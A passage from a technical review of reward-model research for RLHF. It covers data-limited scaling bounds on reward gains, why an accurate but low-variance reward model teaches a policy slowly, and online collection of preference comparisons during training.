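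Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, every answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. With M comparisons, at most 2M answers appear in the data, and on average a share p of them suits any given prompt. If KL is the divergence the policy may use, the expected gain in true reward is at most

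s·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated prompts, so that p is 0.001. The amount of data then limits the gain as follows:

| Comparisons | Divergence beyond which data is the limit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 2.0s |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9s |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6s |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.2s |

This limit applies to every fitting method, including a perfect maximum-likelihood oracle. If a policy's true reward stops improving, that is therefore not by itself evidence that gradient descent failed.

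Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion weights. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than curves proportional to M or √M. The good fit is a little surprising, because real reward models do generalize from one answer to another.

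The experiment varies the amount of data directly, so it can identify data quantity as a cause. In one version the gold model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In another the answer with the higher gold reward always wins, which the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce with any finite reward gap. The rule held in both versions, so a mismatch between the preference model and the choices doesn't seem to explain it. Optimization error is harder to exclude, because the theory predicts the shape of the curve but not its exact height. Networks that extracted only part of the information in each comparison could still follow that curve.

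### Accurate models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. Policy gradient methods sample answers from the policy and make the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy tends to write, the gradient is close to zero.

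They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is now the average variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. This lower bound has no term for accuracy, and dividing v by 1,000 makes it ten times larger.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights using several reward models, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They put all rewards on a common scale. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy rather than from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate model by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its rankings. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two versions of the true reward.

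| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The exact figures mean little because there were only six models, and one of them was designed to break the link with accuracy. In further experiments with reward models of up to eight billion weights and policies of up to about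 three billion, the most accurate reward model again did not necessarily produce the largest gain in true reward.

A reward model that ranks responses accurately but with tiny gaps between their rewards does not contradict the oracle theorems, because it fails their regression assumption. Its predicted win probabilities are too close to one half, which gives it a large squared error. A more troubling result is that in the first couple of passes, the policy gained more true reward from training on an imperfect model than on the true reward itself, which has no error. The problem there is in training the policy, which many theorems treat as exact. The imperfect models' advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward under them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

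The experiment also isolates distribution shift unusually well, because only the source of the answers changed while the prompts, labelling rule and training method stayed the same. Training on the dataset's answers instead of the policy's lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by 7.3 points and raised accuracy on the dataset's answers by 13.2 points.

How much accuracy matters depends on what the reward model is for. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Picking an answer requires only a ranking, so the size of the differences in reward doesn't matter. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using a common policy gradient method. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, while some high-scoring ones did badly,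 especially those whose training had started from a different language model than the policy's. An older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy.

### Collecting comparisons during training

Most reward models learn from a dataset collected beforehand. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a system that works more like the online learners in the theorems. Its reward model and policy both start from a Gemma language model with nine billion weights and update after every 64 comparisons.

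For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. The reward model has 200 small networks attached, which work in pairs to give 100 separate predictions. The system treats disagreement among these predictions as a measure of uncertainty and requests a comparison of the two answers for which the predicted outcomes disagree most. This replaces the confidence sets of the optimistic algorithms with a heuristic that a computer can run.

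With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one that had used 200,000 comparisons of answers from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million comparisons would match a billion, a thousandfold reduction. This projection is far less certain than the tenfold reduction because it extends fitted curves to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times the conventional system's 200,000.

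Both systems fit the reward in a single pass with one step per batch, so a better optimizer is unlikely to explain the saving. The saving more likely comes from the online system comparing answers its current policy writes and picking informative pairs among them. But the two systems also train their policies differently. The online policy needed a small constant added to its training signal, without which its performance eventually collapsed. We therefore can't tell from the overall result how much of the saving comes from better reward predictions.

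A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated the choices in this study through the Bradley-Terry formula. The preference model was therefore correct by construction, and the experiment can't show how well the system would work with people whose choices don't follow that formula. Because the simulator computes the exact win probability of every pair before it draws the outcome, the same runs could have recorded the total squared error that the weaker online assumption bounds, without extra labels. Asghari and colleagues instead report how often the policy's answers beat those of the starting model.

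*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces maximum likelihood with an online update that processes each comparison once, proves guarantees for it, and tests it on a Llama model with eight billion weights. The proof covers linear rewards on fixed features, and the paper leaves features that change during training to future work. No theorem covers Asghari and colleagues' system, in which the features do change.
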